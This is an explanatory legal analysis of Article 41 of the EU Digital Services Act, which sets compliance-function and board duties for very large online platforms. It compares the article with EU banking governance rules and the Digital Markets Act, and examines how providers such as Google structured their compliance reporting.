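# Article 41 of the EU Digital Services Act: the compliance function required of very large online platforms, and what it suggests for AI developers

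## What Article 41 requires and who must comply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the EU's main law on the duties of online intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or spread information supplied by other people. It is a regulation, (EU) 2022/2065, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Article 41 applies only to the largest intermediaries. Each must set up a compliance function of one or more compliance officers who work independently of the teams running the service. The head of the function reports directly to the body that directs the company, usually its board. Article 41 also gives that body duties of its own over the harm the service may do to society. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official legal database, lists the regulation as in force, and a correction of March 2026 does not affect the English version.

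### The tiers of the DSA and the threshold of 45 million users

The DSA's duties build up in layers, and Article 41 belongs to the top one. The lowest layer covers every intermediary, even one that only transmits data. Hosting services, which store information at a user's request, have more duties. Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread their users' material to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do, have more again. The top layer is Section 5 of the DSA's third chapter, which binds only the providers of very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). The European Commission designates these services because they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

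The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that a service with that reach can cause societal risks different in scope and impact from those of smaller services. The test is reach alone, so revenue and headcount don't matter, and the Commission need not find that the service has harmed anyone. Anyone who views or listens to something on the service counts as a user, registered or not, though someone who uses both the website and the app should be counted once where possible. The Commission must adjust the threshold if the EU's population rises or falls by 5% or more from its 2020 level. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) puts the growth since then at 2.7 million people, far too few to require a change, and the Commission left the threshold as it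 was.

A service that crosses the user threshold takes on the top-layer duties only after the Commission adopts a decision designating it. Platforms and search engines publish their user numbers every six months, and the Commission can rely on those, on figures it has requested, or on any other information it holds. If it uses anything beyond the published numbers, it gives the provider ten working days to respond before it decides. The Commission can designate a service even if its provider publishes no numbers.

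Providers can challenge their designation in court. Zalando, an online fashion retailer that sells its own stock alongside that of outside sellers, reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business but only 26.8 million for third-party content. It asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation, and in September 2025 the court upheld the Commission's decision.

The top-layer duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its designation. If the service stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year, the Commission must terminate the designation, and the duties end four months after it notifies the provider of the termination. This has happened once, to the adult site Stripchat in 2025.

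The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, six more by July 2024, and WhatsApp in January 2026. It added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026, and they have until January 2027 to comply, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission's list, updated on 6 November 2026, contains 28 services with a designation in force (25 platforms and three search engines). Twenty-three providers offer them, and 17 of the services fall under Ireland's regulator.

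Article 41 binds the provider, meaning the legal entity that offers the service. On the wording of the article, Google Ireland Ltd. therefore needs one compliance function for its five very large services. WhatsApp Ireland Ltd. and Meta Platforms Ireland Limited belong to the same group but are separate providers, so each needs its own.

A young company may have little compliance structure when it is designated, and four months is a short time to build one. Temu opened its marketplace in the EU in April 2023 and the Commission designated it on 31 May 2024, so its duties as a very large online platform began about seventeen months after it arrived. The provider's first risk assessment is due on the same day as the compliance function, and the compliance officers are supposed to make sure that the assessment is sound, so a provider that appoints its head of compliance in the last week will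 have done the assessment without one.

### The three articles that the function serves

Two of the compliance officers' six tasks cite Articles 34, 35 and 37, and most of the compliance function's work comes from those articles.

Article 34 requires the provider to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise in the EU from the design, working or use of its service. The risks fall into four groups: the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights; negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The provider must do the assessment by the day its duties start, at least once a year after that, and before it deploys any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks (the pre-launch risk assessment).

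Article 35 requires the provider to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it has found, paying particular attention to how those measures affect fundamental rights. It lists eleven examples of measures the provider may take, including changing an interface or a recommender system (the software that selects what a user sees) and verifying users' ages.

Article 37 requires the provider to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The audit covers every duty in the DSA's third chapter, including those in Article 41. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. In either of the last two cases, the auditor also makes recommendations, and the provider then has one month to adopt a report explaining what it will do about them or why it will not follow them.

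### The function, its head and its tasks

In recital 99, the European Parliament and Council justify Article 41 by citing the complexity of the systems that providers deploy and the systemic risks these present to society. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, and they help courts interpret the law but are not binding. The Parliament and Council do not explain why complexity calls for a compliance function. Presumably, an outside regulator cannot follow every change to a recommender system, so somebody inside the company has to, and that person should not answer to the team making the changes.

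Paragraph 1 requires the provider to establish a compliance function that is independent of its operational functions. The function must have access to the management body, the DSA's term for the body that directs the provider, and sufficient authority, stature and resources to monitor the provider's compliance with the whole DSA. This covers more than systemic risk, including, for example, how the provider handles users' complaints and labels advertisements. The function consists of one or more officers, including its head, so one person could in principle be the whole function, though it is hard to see how one person could have the resources to monitor a service with 100 million users.

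Paragraph 2 requires the management body to ensure that the head of compliance is an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for the function, and that all compliance officers have the professional qualifications, knowledge, experience and ability needed for their tasks. The head reports directly to the management body, and may raise concerns and warn it when systemic risks or breaches of the DSA affect or could affect the provider.

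The word "may" gives the head of compliance a right, not a duty, to raise concerns with the management body, and the same sentence preserves that body's own responsibilities. The head can therefore raise an objection to a new feature with the management body, but Article 41 gives the head no power to stop the launch.

The last sentence of paragraph 2 requires the management body's prior approval before the head of the compliance function can be removed. An executive who resents the head's advice therefore can't dismiss the head unilaterally. The rule protects the head less if the management body shares that resentment, because it needs no particular grounds to approve the removal and no regulator has to consent. The other compliance officers have no such protection.

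Paragraph 3 gives the compliance officers six tasks:

- (a) cooperating with the Commission and with the Digital Services Coordinator, the national DSA regulator, of the country where the provider is established;
- (b) ensuring that the provider identifies all systemic risks and reports on them properly, and that it takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them;
- (c) organising and supervising the provider's activities relating to the independent audit;
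- (d) informing and advising management and employees about their duties under the DSA;
- (e) monitoring the provider's compliance with those duties;
- (f) monitoring, where it applies, the provider's compliance with commitments under the DSA's codes of conduct and crisis protocols, which are voluntary agreements on particular risks or emergencies.

An officer can advise, monitor and cooperate well even if the company then behaves badly. Task (b) is different because the officer must *ensure* that effective measures are taken, which depends on engineers and executives whom Article 41 gives the officer no authority to direct. Read literally, task (b) would also draw the compliance function into operational work, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that paragraph 1 requires. The reading that fits both paragraphs is that officers check whether the assessment and the measures are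 adequate, insist on changes where they are not, and go to the management body if the changes are not made. Recital 99 does not settle the question, since it says officers should be able both to "operationalise measures" and to monitor compliance.

Under the same recital, providers should ensure that the compliance function is involved, properly and in good time, in all issues relating to the DSA, including the strategy for assessing and mitigating risk. Article 41 does not repeat this. The Commission could make a good argument that an officer who learns of a feature after its launch cannot perform task (b), but any duty to consult would be inferred from that task rather than expressly stated in the article.

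Paragraph 4 requires the provider to give the Digital Services Coordinator and the Commission the name and contact details of the head of its compliance function. The provider does not need their approval for the appointment and does not have to publish the name.

### What the management body must do itself

The remaining three paragraphs impose duties directly on the management body. Their wording closely follows EU banking law.

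Under paragraph 5, the management body must define, oversee and be accountable for the governance arrangements that secure the compliance function's independence. These include the division of responsibilities within the provider, the prevention of conflicts of interest and the sound management of systemic risks. If the head of compliance also runs a product team, for example, the management body is at fault, as is whoever assigned the two roles.

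Paragraph 6 requires the management body to approve the strategies and policies for taking up, managing, monitoring and mitigating systemic risks, and to review them at least once a year. A bank "takes up" risk deliberately, because lending is its business, and its board decides how much. Applied to a platform, the phrase implies that the board should decide how much risk to minors or to elections it will accept from, say, a more engaging video feed, rather than let that level result from many small product decisions.

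Paragraph 7 requires the management body to devote sufficient time to risk management measures, take an active part in the decisions, and ensure adequate resources for managing systemic risks. These resources are broader than those in paragraph 1, which cover what the compliance function needs in order to monitor. They include everything the company spends on managing the risks, including on content moderators and safety engineers.

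The management body has duties in four of the seven paragraphs (2, 5, 6 and 7), while the officers' tasks are all in paragraph 3. The provider as a legal entity is responsible for paragraphs 1 and 4. Suppose a risk assessment leaves out an obvious danger to children. If the officers never examined it, they have failed at task (b). If the head of compliance saw the gap and warned the management body, which did nothing, the officers have done what Article 41 lets them do, and the management body has failed under paragraph 7 and probably paragraph 5. If the officers missed the danger because two people had to cover the entire DSA, the provider has breached paragraph 1. The provider is the one fined in all three cases, but the company has to change something different in each.

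### Where the function sits in the three lines model

Companies commonly describe this kind of arrangement with the three lines model, which is standard in banking and promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The first line is the operating teams, who are responsible for the risks because their decisions create them. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who advise the first line, challenge it and monitor what it does. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the work of the other two and gives the board independent assurance about whether they are doing their jobs.

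When a platform changes its recommender system, for example, the engineers and product managers who design the change are the first line. They are responsible for working out how it might affect teenage users and for building the safeguards. Compliance officers in the second line test that analysis and tell the management body if they find it inadequate. Months later, internal auditors might sample this launch and check whether the officers saw the analysis in time and whether anyone acted on their comments.

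Article 41's compliance function belongs in the second line. It is not part of the first line because it must be independent of operations. It is also not part of the third, because it advises staff, follows up on mitigation and organises the provider's side of the external audit, so it cannot give independent assurance about the result.

Article 41 does not require an internal audit function. A provider can comply with just two lines of defence, its operational teams and its compliance function. The independent audit under Article 37 fills part of the gap because it covers the compliance function, but the auditor is external, typically comes once a year, and judges only compliance with the DSA. An internal auditor can examine whatever concerns the board at any time of year. Without one, the only person inside the company who can tell the management body how well the compliance function works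 is the head of that function.

### Who supervises, and the maximum fine

Only the Commission can supervise and enforce Article 41, because Article 56 gives it exclusive power over Section 5 of Chapter III, which includes Article 41. More generally, the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes supervision of the DSA as shared between the Commission and the national Digital Services Coordinators, who make up the Board. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, learns the name of each Irish provider's head of compliance, can expect that person's cooperation, and can demand the documents behind a risk assessment, but it cannot itself fine the provider for having a weak compliance function.

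The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the DSA up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year. It must consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach when setting the amount. It can also fine a provider up to 1% for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests for information. This is a particular risk for compliance officers, since dealing with the Commission is the first of their tasks. By November 2026 the Commission had fined three providers under the DSA: X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

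A breach of Article 41 also triggers a procedure that may trouble a provider's directors more than a modest fine would. When the Commission finds that a provider has infringed any part of Section 5, it must require an action plan to fix the breach that includes a further independent audit of whether the provider has carried out the plan. The Board has a month to give its opinion on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether it is good enough. If the provider does not comply with the decision, the Commission can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

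## Reading the terms the Act does not define

The DSA does not define "management body", "independent", "sufficient authority, stature and resources" or "ensuring", and a provider cannot tell whether it complies with Article 41 until it has decided what they mean. Nearly all of these terms come from EU banking law, which has used them since 2013 and has a regulator that explains them. Banking law is therefore the best guide to their meaning, but the DSA departs from it in several places, sometimes asking for more and sometimes for less. Banks also have supervisors who vet their senior control staff, and platforms do not.

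### How the banking language arrived

The European Commission's *Single Market For Digital Services (Digital Services Act)* (2020), the proposal that became the DSA, contained a much more limited rule. Its Article 32, headed "Compliance officers", required very large platforms to appoint one or more officers, give them resources, let them work independently and have them report to "the highest management level". The officers could be employees or outside contractors. Their four tasks were cooperating with regulators, organising the audit, advising staff and monitoring compliance, and none of these mentioned systemic risk. The proposal included no head of compliance, no protection against removal and no duties for the board. Article 32 resembles the EU's rules on data protection officers, who may also be contractors and report to the highest management level.

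The fuller text had appeared by November 2021 in the negotiating position of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The Council kept the four tasks and rewrote most of the rest. It added the independent function and its head, the bar on removal, the task of ensuring that systemic risks are identified and mitigated, and the three paragraphs of duties for the management body. Agence Europe's *Member States to discuss EU Council Presidency's latest DSA compromise text* reports that on 17 November ambassadors were to discuss a compromise text from Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency. Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopts common position on Digital Services Act* reports that the Council adopted its position on 25 November. Talks with the Parliament followed in 2022.

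Three changes in wording give the provider more discretion under the adopted Act than under the Council's position. The Council wanted the head of compliance to report to the management body "independent from senior management", but the Act omits those words. The Council also required the management body to appoint the head, whereas the Act requires it only to ensure that the head is an independent senior manager, so an executive could make the appointment. Finally, the Act replaces "segregation of duties", an accountant's term for making sure that no one person controls a process from end to end, with the looser "division of responsibilities".

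Article 41 also drops the explicit option of using contractors. It neither allows nor forbids them, though it is hard to see how an outside contractor could be a "senior manager" of the provider.

### Article 41 beside the bank rule

The Capital Requirements Directive (2013/36/EU) contains the EU's governance rules for banks. Its Article 76, in *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, is plainly the model for Article 41. The EU has since amended the directive through Directive 2024/1619 (CRD VI). Member states had to apply most of the changes from 11 January 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024).

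| Subject | Article 76 in 2013 | Article 76 after CRD VI | Article 41 DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function covered | Risk management | Risk management, compliance and internal audit | Compliance |
| Strategies for "taking up, managing, monitoring and mitigating" risks | Management body approves them and reviews them periodically | Review at least every two years | Review at least once a year |
| Time | Management body devotes "sufficient time" to risk issues | Unchanged | Management body devotes "sufficient time" to risk management measures |
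| Head of function | "independent senior manager with distinct responsibility"; simpler banks may use another senior person who has no conflict of interest | Same for all three heads, but no exception for internal audit | Same words, no exception |
| Direct reporting | To the management body "in its supervisory function", where necessary | To the same body, independently of executive directors as well as senior management | To the management body, always |
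| Removal of the head | Needs prior approval of the management body "in its supervisory function" | Same for all three heads | Needs prior approval of the management body |

The model for Article 41 was a bank's *risk management* function. In 2013 Article 76 had no rules for a bank's compliance function, and CRD VI added them only after the DSA was in force. So the DSA's compliance officers largely do a risk officer's job, despite their title. A provider that staffs the function only with lawyers who check whether it has met each legal duty has probably misread Article 41.

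Article 41 copies some of its wording from banking law carelessly. A bank's management body approves strategies for the risks that the bank "is or might be exposed to", which makes sense because a bank that lends badly loses its own money. Article 41(6) repeats the phrase for systemic risks, but those fall mostly on users and the public. The compliance head's right to warn the management body has the same flaw, since it applies where risks "affect or may affect" the provider. Read literally, this would let the head warn about a harm to teenagers only if it might also affect the company. That can't be right, because Article 34 is about risks to society. The better reading is that any systemic risk affects the provider, because the provider is legally required to assess and reduce it.

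Article 41 also leaves out parts of the bank rule that would have been useful. Significant banks must have a risk committee made up only of non-executive directors. That committee and the management body in its supervisory function decide what information on risk they receive, in what format and how often. The risk management function must be actively involved in all material risk management decisions. Without these requirements, a platform's board can rely on whatever the executives choose to show it, subject to its general duty to take an active part in risk management.

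### "Management body" and the missing words about supervision

The banking directive defines the management body as the body or bodies, appointed under national law, with the power to set the bank's strategy and overall direction and to oversee management's decisions. It includes the people who effectively direct the business, so the term covers both the executives who run the bank and the directors who oversee them. The directive uses "management body in its supervisory function" when it refers only to the oversight role.

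The same test works reasonably well for the DSA. A steering committee of department heads fails it, whatever its title, if it has no power over the provider's strategy. The test is less decisive in countries such as Germany, where large companies have a management board of executives and a separate supervisory board. Article 41 preserves the body's responsibilities "in its supervisory and managerial functions", which suggests that both boards count, but it does not specify which one must approve removing the head of compliance.

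In a bank, that approval must come from the management body in its supervisory function, that is, acting as overseer of management. The DSA omits those words, which matters most where the executives are also the board. Suppose a provider has four directors, each of whom also runs part of the business, and the head of compliance has objected to a feature that all four want. Article 41's wording would let those four approve the head's dismissal. A significant bank must also have non-executive directors to sit on its risk committee, and CRD VI bars the chair of a bank's supervisory function from also being chief executive.

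Supervisory guidance reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service, attributes some of the excessive risk-taking at banks to inadequate oversight and challenge from the supervisory side of their management bodies. Legislators wrote the banking rules in response, and Article 41 adopts their structure but omits the phrase that identifies who must do the overseeing.

For the removal clause itself, the argument against reading the phrase back in seems stronger. A provider facing a fine could fairly object to a duty that it can find only by consulting a directive for banks. The Council also had the bank rule as its model and still left the words out of its 2021 text, and the adopted Act then omitted "independent from senior management" too. The argument for reading the phrase in is that Article 41 aims at independence and borrows the rest of the sentence from banking law, and that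 a bar on removal achieves little if the people whom the head of compliance has criticised can lift it.

Paragraph 5 is a better basis for nearly the same result. It makes the management body accountable for preventing conflicts of interest in the arrangements that secure the function's independence. An executive voting to dismiss someone who opposed that executive's own product has an obvious conflict, and if the whole board consists of such executives, every member who votes has a conflict. A provider with such a board would be wise to appoint at least one director with no operational role, even though Article 41 does not explicitly require one.

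Commentary on the DSA has mostly focused on other questions. The DSA Observatory's *The General Approach of the Council on the Digital Services Act* examines the Council text that contained the new governance duties, but focuses on the exclusive enforcement powers that text gave the Commission. The debate over what "management body" means is more developed in banking, where the European Banking Authority (EBA) is revising its guidelines on internal governance to reflect CRD VI. It opened a consultation on a draft in August 2025 (EBA, 2025).

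The European Banking Federation, in EBF (2025), objected that the draft deletes a sentence telling supervisors to take account of national law and specify, where necessary, which body holds which function. It argues that board structures vary because national legislators deliberately chose different ones. A separate *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD*, which the EBA published, argues that where the directors on a single board manage and supervise collectively, giving them separate individual responsibilities may conflict with their collective responsibility under company law.

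Platforms could make both arguments, but the federation's is weaker for them. It relies partly on the bank rule being a directive, which each member state must turn into national law and can adapt. The DSA is a regulation and leaves no such room. National law still determines what boards a company has, but a provider must comply with Article 41 even if its board structure makes independence awkward.

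### What makes a function "independent"

The EBA's guidelines of 2021 translate the word into organisational tests. Asked about Article 76, the EBA (2022) restated the directive's wording and referred to those guidelines for the detail. They set four conditions for treating a control function as independent:

- its staff perform no operational tasks within the activities that they monitor;
- it is organisationally separate from those activities;
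- its head is not subordinate to anyone who manages them;
- its staff's pay does not depend on how those activities perform.

All four conditions make sense for a platform. An officer who spends half the week deciding which posts to remove fails the first, because the compliance function must monitor content moderation. A head of compliance who answers to the chief product officer fails the third. A bonus tied to growth in users or advertising revenue fails the fourth. This is perhaps the easiest condition to overlook, since a company may pay everyone on the same bonus scheme without thinking of it as a compliance matter.

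"Independent" in Article 41 means independent of the operational functions. For the head, it must also mean independent enough of other executives to report directly to the management body. None of the conditions requires independence from the company as a whole, so the officers are still employees and the company can still set their budget. CRD VI is stricter, because a bank's control functions must now also be independent of the executive members of the management body. That requirement is hard to read into the DSA, which lost even the reference to senior management.

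According to PwC's *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU*, control functions should be independent by having adequate powers, standing, and direct access to the management body in its supervisory function when they need to raise a problem. The draft guidelines also delete the word "independent" from two passages. In GBIC (2025), the joint committee of the German banking associations called the deletion unnecessary and described the independence of control functions as a fundamental principle of governance. The committee was asking for consistency with Article 76, not for a stricter rule.

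### "Sufficient authority, stature and resources"

The DSA does not distinguish authority from stature, but authority can be read as formal powers, such as demanding documents, questioning engineers and putting an item on the board's agenda, and stature as the rank and standing that make other managers take the officer seriously. A head of compliance may have all these powers on paper and still be too junior for a vice-president to take seriously. The EBA's guidelines address this by requiring banks to place the head of compliance high enough in the hierarchy to have the necessary authority and stature.

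On resources, the guidelines call for enough qualified staff, continuing training, suitable IT systems and access to information about every business line. Access may be the hardest of these for a platform to provide. Officers who cannot see the results of experiments on a recommender system, or who see only a summary by the team that ran them, have little basis for monitoring it. Neither the guidelines nor the DSA gives a staffing ratio.

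"Sufficient" has to be measured against the purpose given in Article 41(1), which is monitoring the provider's compliance with the whole DSA. The number of compliance officers a provider needs therefore depends on how much there is to monitor, including how many services it runs, how many languages they cover and how many product changes it makes each month. Comparing headcount with a rival's is less useful, because the rival may be understaffed too. A provider that can show how it worked out the number of officers it needs is in a much better position than one that hired as many as its budget allowed, even if both arrive at the same number.

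The DSA is stricter than the bank rule in one respect. If a bank's size and complexity do not justify a specially appointed head of compliance, the bank may give the role to another senior person who has no conflict of interest. Article 41 has no such exception, so a very large service with few employees cannot argue that it is too small for a separate head of compliance.

### How far the banking guidance carries over

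The EBA's guidelines are addressed to banks and their supervisors, and they do not bind platforms or the Commission when it enforces the DSA. EU courts interpret a term by its wording, context and purpose, so the use of the same words in another law is evidence of their meaning but does not settle it. The four conditions for independence carry over well to platforms because they describe how an organisation works and do not depend on anything specific to banking, but provisions that rely on a supervisor do not carry over.

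Banks and their supervisors have many exchanges about internal control. The supervisor of a significant bank should be told promptly when the management body has approved the removal of a head of an internal control function, and the main reasons for it. Both the bank and the supervisor must check that the heads of these functions are suitable, as EBF notes in its comments on the draft guidelines. CRD VI also requires banks to keep written statements of the duties of executive directors, senior managers and the holders of key functions, and to give them to the supervisor on request. When a supervisor asks why a bank's risk team has lost a third of its staff, their conversation gives "sufficient" a meaning. Platforms learn what the term means from an annual auditor, or from the Commission after something has gone wrong.

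Penalties also differ. Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024) notes that the amended banking regime extends penalties to key function holders and other senior staff. National rules must allow fines on individuals of up to €5 million and periodic penalties of up to €50,000 a day. Under the DSA, the provider pays the fine. A platform executive who understaffs the compliance function therefore risks the company's money and perhaps a job, while a banker may also face a personal fine.

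These gaps are a better reason to read Article 41 strictly than loosely, though one could argue that words copied from banking lose their force without the rules that support them there. A bank's directors have a selfish reason to listen to the risk officer, because bad loans can bankrupt the bank. A platform may profit from a feature that harms its users, at least for a while, and nobody outside the company vets the head of compliance. Compliance therefore depends more on the internal safeguards, so a provider should treat the banking tests of independence as a minimum.

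### What "ensuring" adds

The banking text also helps interpret "ensure", the most awkward word in the officers' tasks. Under the 2013 rule, a bank's risk management function "ensures that all material risks are identified, measured and properly reported". Few would read this as requiring risk officers to identify every risk themselves or take over responsibility from the people making the loans. The same article leaves overall responsibility for risk with the management body. This supports reading Article 41 as requiring officers to test the work of others and escalate problems they cannot get fixed.

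But Article 41 goes further than the 2013 bank rule on which it is modelled. It drops "measured", presumably because nobody can measure harm to an election the way a bank measures exposure to a borrower. It also requires officers to ensure that reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures are taken, a task the 2013 rule did not give risk officers. CRD VI has since moved in that direction, giving a bank's risk management function "control over the effective implementation of the risk strategy" and requiring its compliance function to assess and mitigate compliance risk.

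The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law to keep digital markets open to competition, applies to "gatekeepers", the large companies that businesses must go through to reach their customers. Its rule on compliance functions, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 28 Compliance function*, matches Article 41 almost sentence for sentence, including the independent senior manager, the bar on removal and the annual review by the management body. It also omits "in its supervisory function" from the removal clause, which makes it less likely that the omission is a slip in the DSA alone. The DMA's copying is even rougher in places. For example, it requires the management body to approve strategies for "taking up, managing and monitoring the compliance", though a company takes up risks rather than compliance.

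The DMA gives compliance officers no task on systemic risk. They organise, monitor and supervise the measures that aim to ensure compliance, and their head may warn the management body where risks of non-compliance arise. This is a more conventional compliance job, because most of the DMA's duties are specific things a gatekeeper must or must not do. The DSA's officers must also judge whether a measure against, say, the spread of illegal content is reasonable, proportionate and effective, which takes more than knowledge of the rules.

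"Ensuring" is hard to read as another word for monitoring. Article 41 uses "monitoring" for two of the officers' other tasks, and legislators used milder verbs for a nearly identical function in the DMA. An officer who reads the risk assessment, writes a critical memo and moves on has only monitored. To ensure, the officer has to follow the problem until an adequate measure is in place or the management body has made a recorded decision on the officer's objection.

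## Deciding which board is responsible and what it must do

A recorded decision on an officer's objection is of little use if the body that makes it cannot enforce it. This is a problem in multinational groups because Article 41 gives its duties to the management body of the provider, which is often an Irish subsidiary, while executives at a parent company abroad decide what the product does. To comply with Article 41, the provider has to identify its management body first, because until then the head of compliance has nobody to report to.

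### The candidates

The subsidiary's own board fits the wording best, since the subsidiary is the provider. Its directors have formal power over the company's strategy, which is the test in the banking directive, and they owe their duties to the subsidiary, not the parent. The practical objection is that the parent, as sole shareholder, can replace the directors, and the engineers who build the service may work for other companies in the group. If the directors are local heads of sales or finance, they may also rank well below the product executives whose decisions they are supposed to oversee.

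A committee of that board could give the subject more time and exclude directors who run operations, much like the risk committee that significant banks must have. But the DSA has no provision for delegating the management body's duties, so it is safer if the committee prepares the decisions and the full board approves the yearly strategies and any removal of the head of compliance. A committee adds little on a board of three or four people.

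*DSA Recital 99* gives some support for reporting to the chief executive. It has the head of compliance report to "the management" of the provider, which could describe a chief executive. A chief executive can also order changes quickly. But Article 41 prevails over the recital, and it refers to a *body*. The chief executive also runs the operations that the compliance function monitors. X began with this arrangement and later moved the reporting line to its board. Irish law allows some private companies to have a single director, and a provider with only one director would have the same problem, even though that director would be its board.

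The parent's board usually has the real power, but it belongs to a different company. If the head of compliance reported only to that board, the provider would breach paragraph 2, even if the parent was well informed. Reporting to both the parent's board and the subsidiary's makes more sense, because a warning then reaches people who can change the product worldwide. This duplicates some paperwork, and the subsidiary's directors may stop asking questions because they assume the parent's directors have dealt with the matter.

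Most groups should therefore designate the subsidiary's board and add a written reporting line to the parent's board or one of its committees. They also need an agreement that lets the subsidiary's board hold back a feature in the EU. Without that agreement, the reporting line gives the parent better information but gives the subsidiary no more power.

### What the platforms chose

Google chose the board of its subsidiary Google Ireland Limited as the management body, according to the accounting firm EY's audit report on Google Play (Google, 2025). The compliance function reports to the board at quarterly meetings, and at additional ones when needed. EY reached a positive conclusion on all seven paragraphs of Article 41 for the year to 31 May 2025. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), which covers all five of its very large services, contains recommendations from EY on the risk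 assessment and mitigation duties in Articles 34 and 35 but none on Article 41.

Google's documents also show how much the subsidiary relies on the parent. The Irish company's management accepts sole responsibility for YouTube's compliance processes in a statement in Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024). It also says it has "requested" that the American company Google LLC and its relevant subsidiaries take certain action necessary to comply. A request is weaker than an instruction, and management does not say in the statement what would happen if they refused.

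EY's contract for that audit refers to an "Audit Committee" that approved the engagement in advance and would learn of any information withheld from EY. This is presumably the parent's committee, because American rules require a listed company's audit committee to approve such work by the group's financial auditor. If so, the parent's directors already have a role in the DSA audit, though that role does not come from Article 41.

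Teams that serve the whole group do much of the work on systemic risks. Google's risk assessment (2025) describes central teams, such as Trust and Safety, that lead efforts to mitigate particular risks across its services. Google also has a steering committee on children and families, made up of executives and leaders from the relevant services. That committee may well have more influence over a feature for teenagers than the Irish board does, but it is not the provider's management body.

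Google's compliance function under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) reports directly to the Audit and Compliance Committee of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent (Google, 2025). Meta (2024) describes regular direct reporting to an independent committee of its parent company's board. The parent's board is the natural choice under the DMA because the Commission designates the corporate group as the gatekeeper. These arrangements suggest that an EU compliance function can report to a committee of the parent's board, though they don't show who receives DSA reports. A group that already reports this way under the DMA would find it hard to argue that doing so under another law is impractical.

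Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists the DSA audits and implementation reports for Facebook and Instagram under the provider, Meta Platforms Ireland Limited. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) on X is addressed to the directors of X's Irish company. This is weak evidence of who oversees compliance, because auditors normally address a report to the company that hired them.

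TikTok, Microsoft and Amazon also offer their very large services through subsidiaries in Ireland or Luxembourg, so they face the same choice as Google. Zalando and the Wikimedia Foundation do not face this choice, because each is both the provider and the top company. Zalando has separate management and supervisory boards, so it must instead decide which board approves what.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audits of 23 services but does not record which body each provider chose, so it cannot show whether one structure works better than another. Between 88% and 96% of the auditors' conclusions were positive, depending on the paragraph of Article 41. The share was lowest for paragraph 7, which covers the management body's time, involvement and resources. All the negative conclusions concerned a single platform, which KPMG does not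 name.

The redactions remove more information about people than about structure. Google's implementation report redacts its general information section as personal data, and the YouTube audit omits the names of EY's contact at Google and of those who signed the contract. The Commission and the Irish regulator receive the complete versions, with reasons for each removal. EY also says it inspected "excerpts of minutes" but does not say how many additional meetings there were or how long they lasted, or give any example of the board changing what management proposed. This is a more serious gap for an outside reader.

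### What paragraphs 5 to 7 require in practice

Paragraphs 5 to 7 amount to five tasks for the board. The DSA does not prescribe a form of proof for any of them, but an auditor or the Commission will want documents from the time of the decision.

| Task | What the board does | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Set governance arrangements (paragraph 5) | Adopts a charter for the compliance function, names the executive responsible for each systemic risk and sets rules on conflicts of interest | The dated charter and resolution, the list of responsibilities, and a register of conflicts showing how the board resolved each |
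| Approve and review risk strategies (paragraph 6) | Decides at least once a year which risks to accept, which to reduce and how | The version that the board approved, with minutes showing any changes it required |
| Give sufficient time (paragraph 7) | Reads and discusses the papers while it can still affect the outcome | The dates when directors received the papers, and start and finish times for each item |
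| Take part in decisions (paragraph 7) | Chooses between options on the most serious risks | Minutes giving the options, the head of compliance's advice, the decision and the reasons |
| Ensure adequate resources (paragraph 7) | Compares what the teams managing the risks need with what they will get | The request, the approved budget, reasons for any shortfall, and later figures on unfilled posts |

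A strategy under paragraph 6 should be specific enough that someone could breach it. For example, a board could decide that the service will never recommend children's accounts to adults who don't know them, and that a product team needs the board's approval to test any exception. A promise to take child safety seriously is too vague because it doesn't commit the company to anything.

For Google Play, EY's evidence on paragraph 6 was that the board had reviewed and approved an assurance plan presented by the compliance function. According to EY, the plan included the strategies and policies for dealing with systemic risks. But an assurance plan ordinarily sets out how the work will be checked, not how much risk to accept. It is also odd for the second line to bring the strategy to the board when executives in the first line must carry it out. A provider would be in a stronger position if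 the board received one paper from the executives responsible for the risks and another from the head of compliance commenting on the first.

Google's definitions for paragraph 7 require less than the article does. Google treats the board as actively involved if it regularly receives information about risk management decisions and "has the opportunity to consider, raise queries, and input", so a board could meet the definition without saying anything. Under Google's definition, the board devotes "sufficient time" if it makes time available at scheduled meetings and is available for other meetings as required. EY judged the pattern of meetings reasonable, and the board confirmed to EY that it had devoted enough time.

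In Google's defence, the DSA defines neither term, and an auditor cannot measure attention by counting questions. Still, Article 41 requires active involvement in the decisions, which means more than learning about decisions others have made. Minutes showing that a director's question changed a decision would be much better evidence of involvement than a list of meetings.

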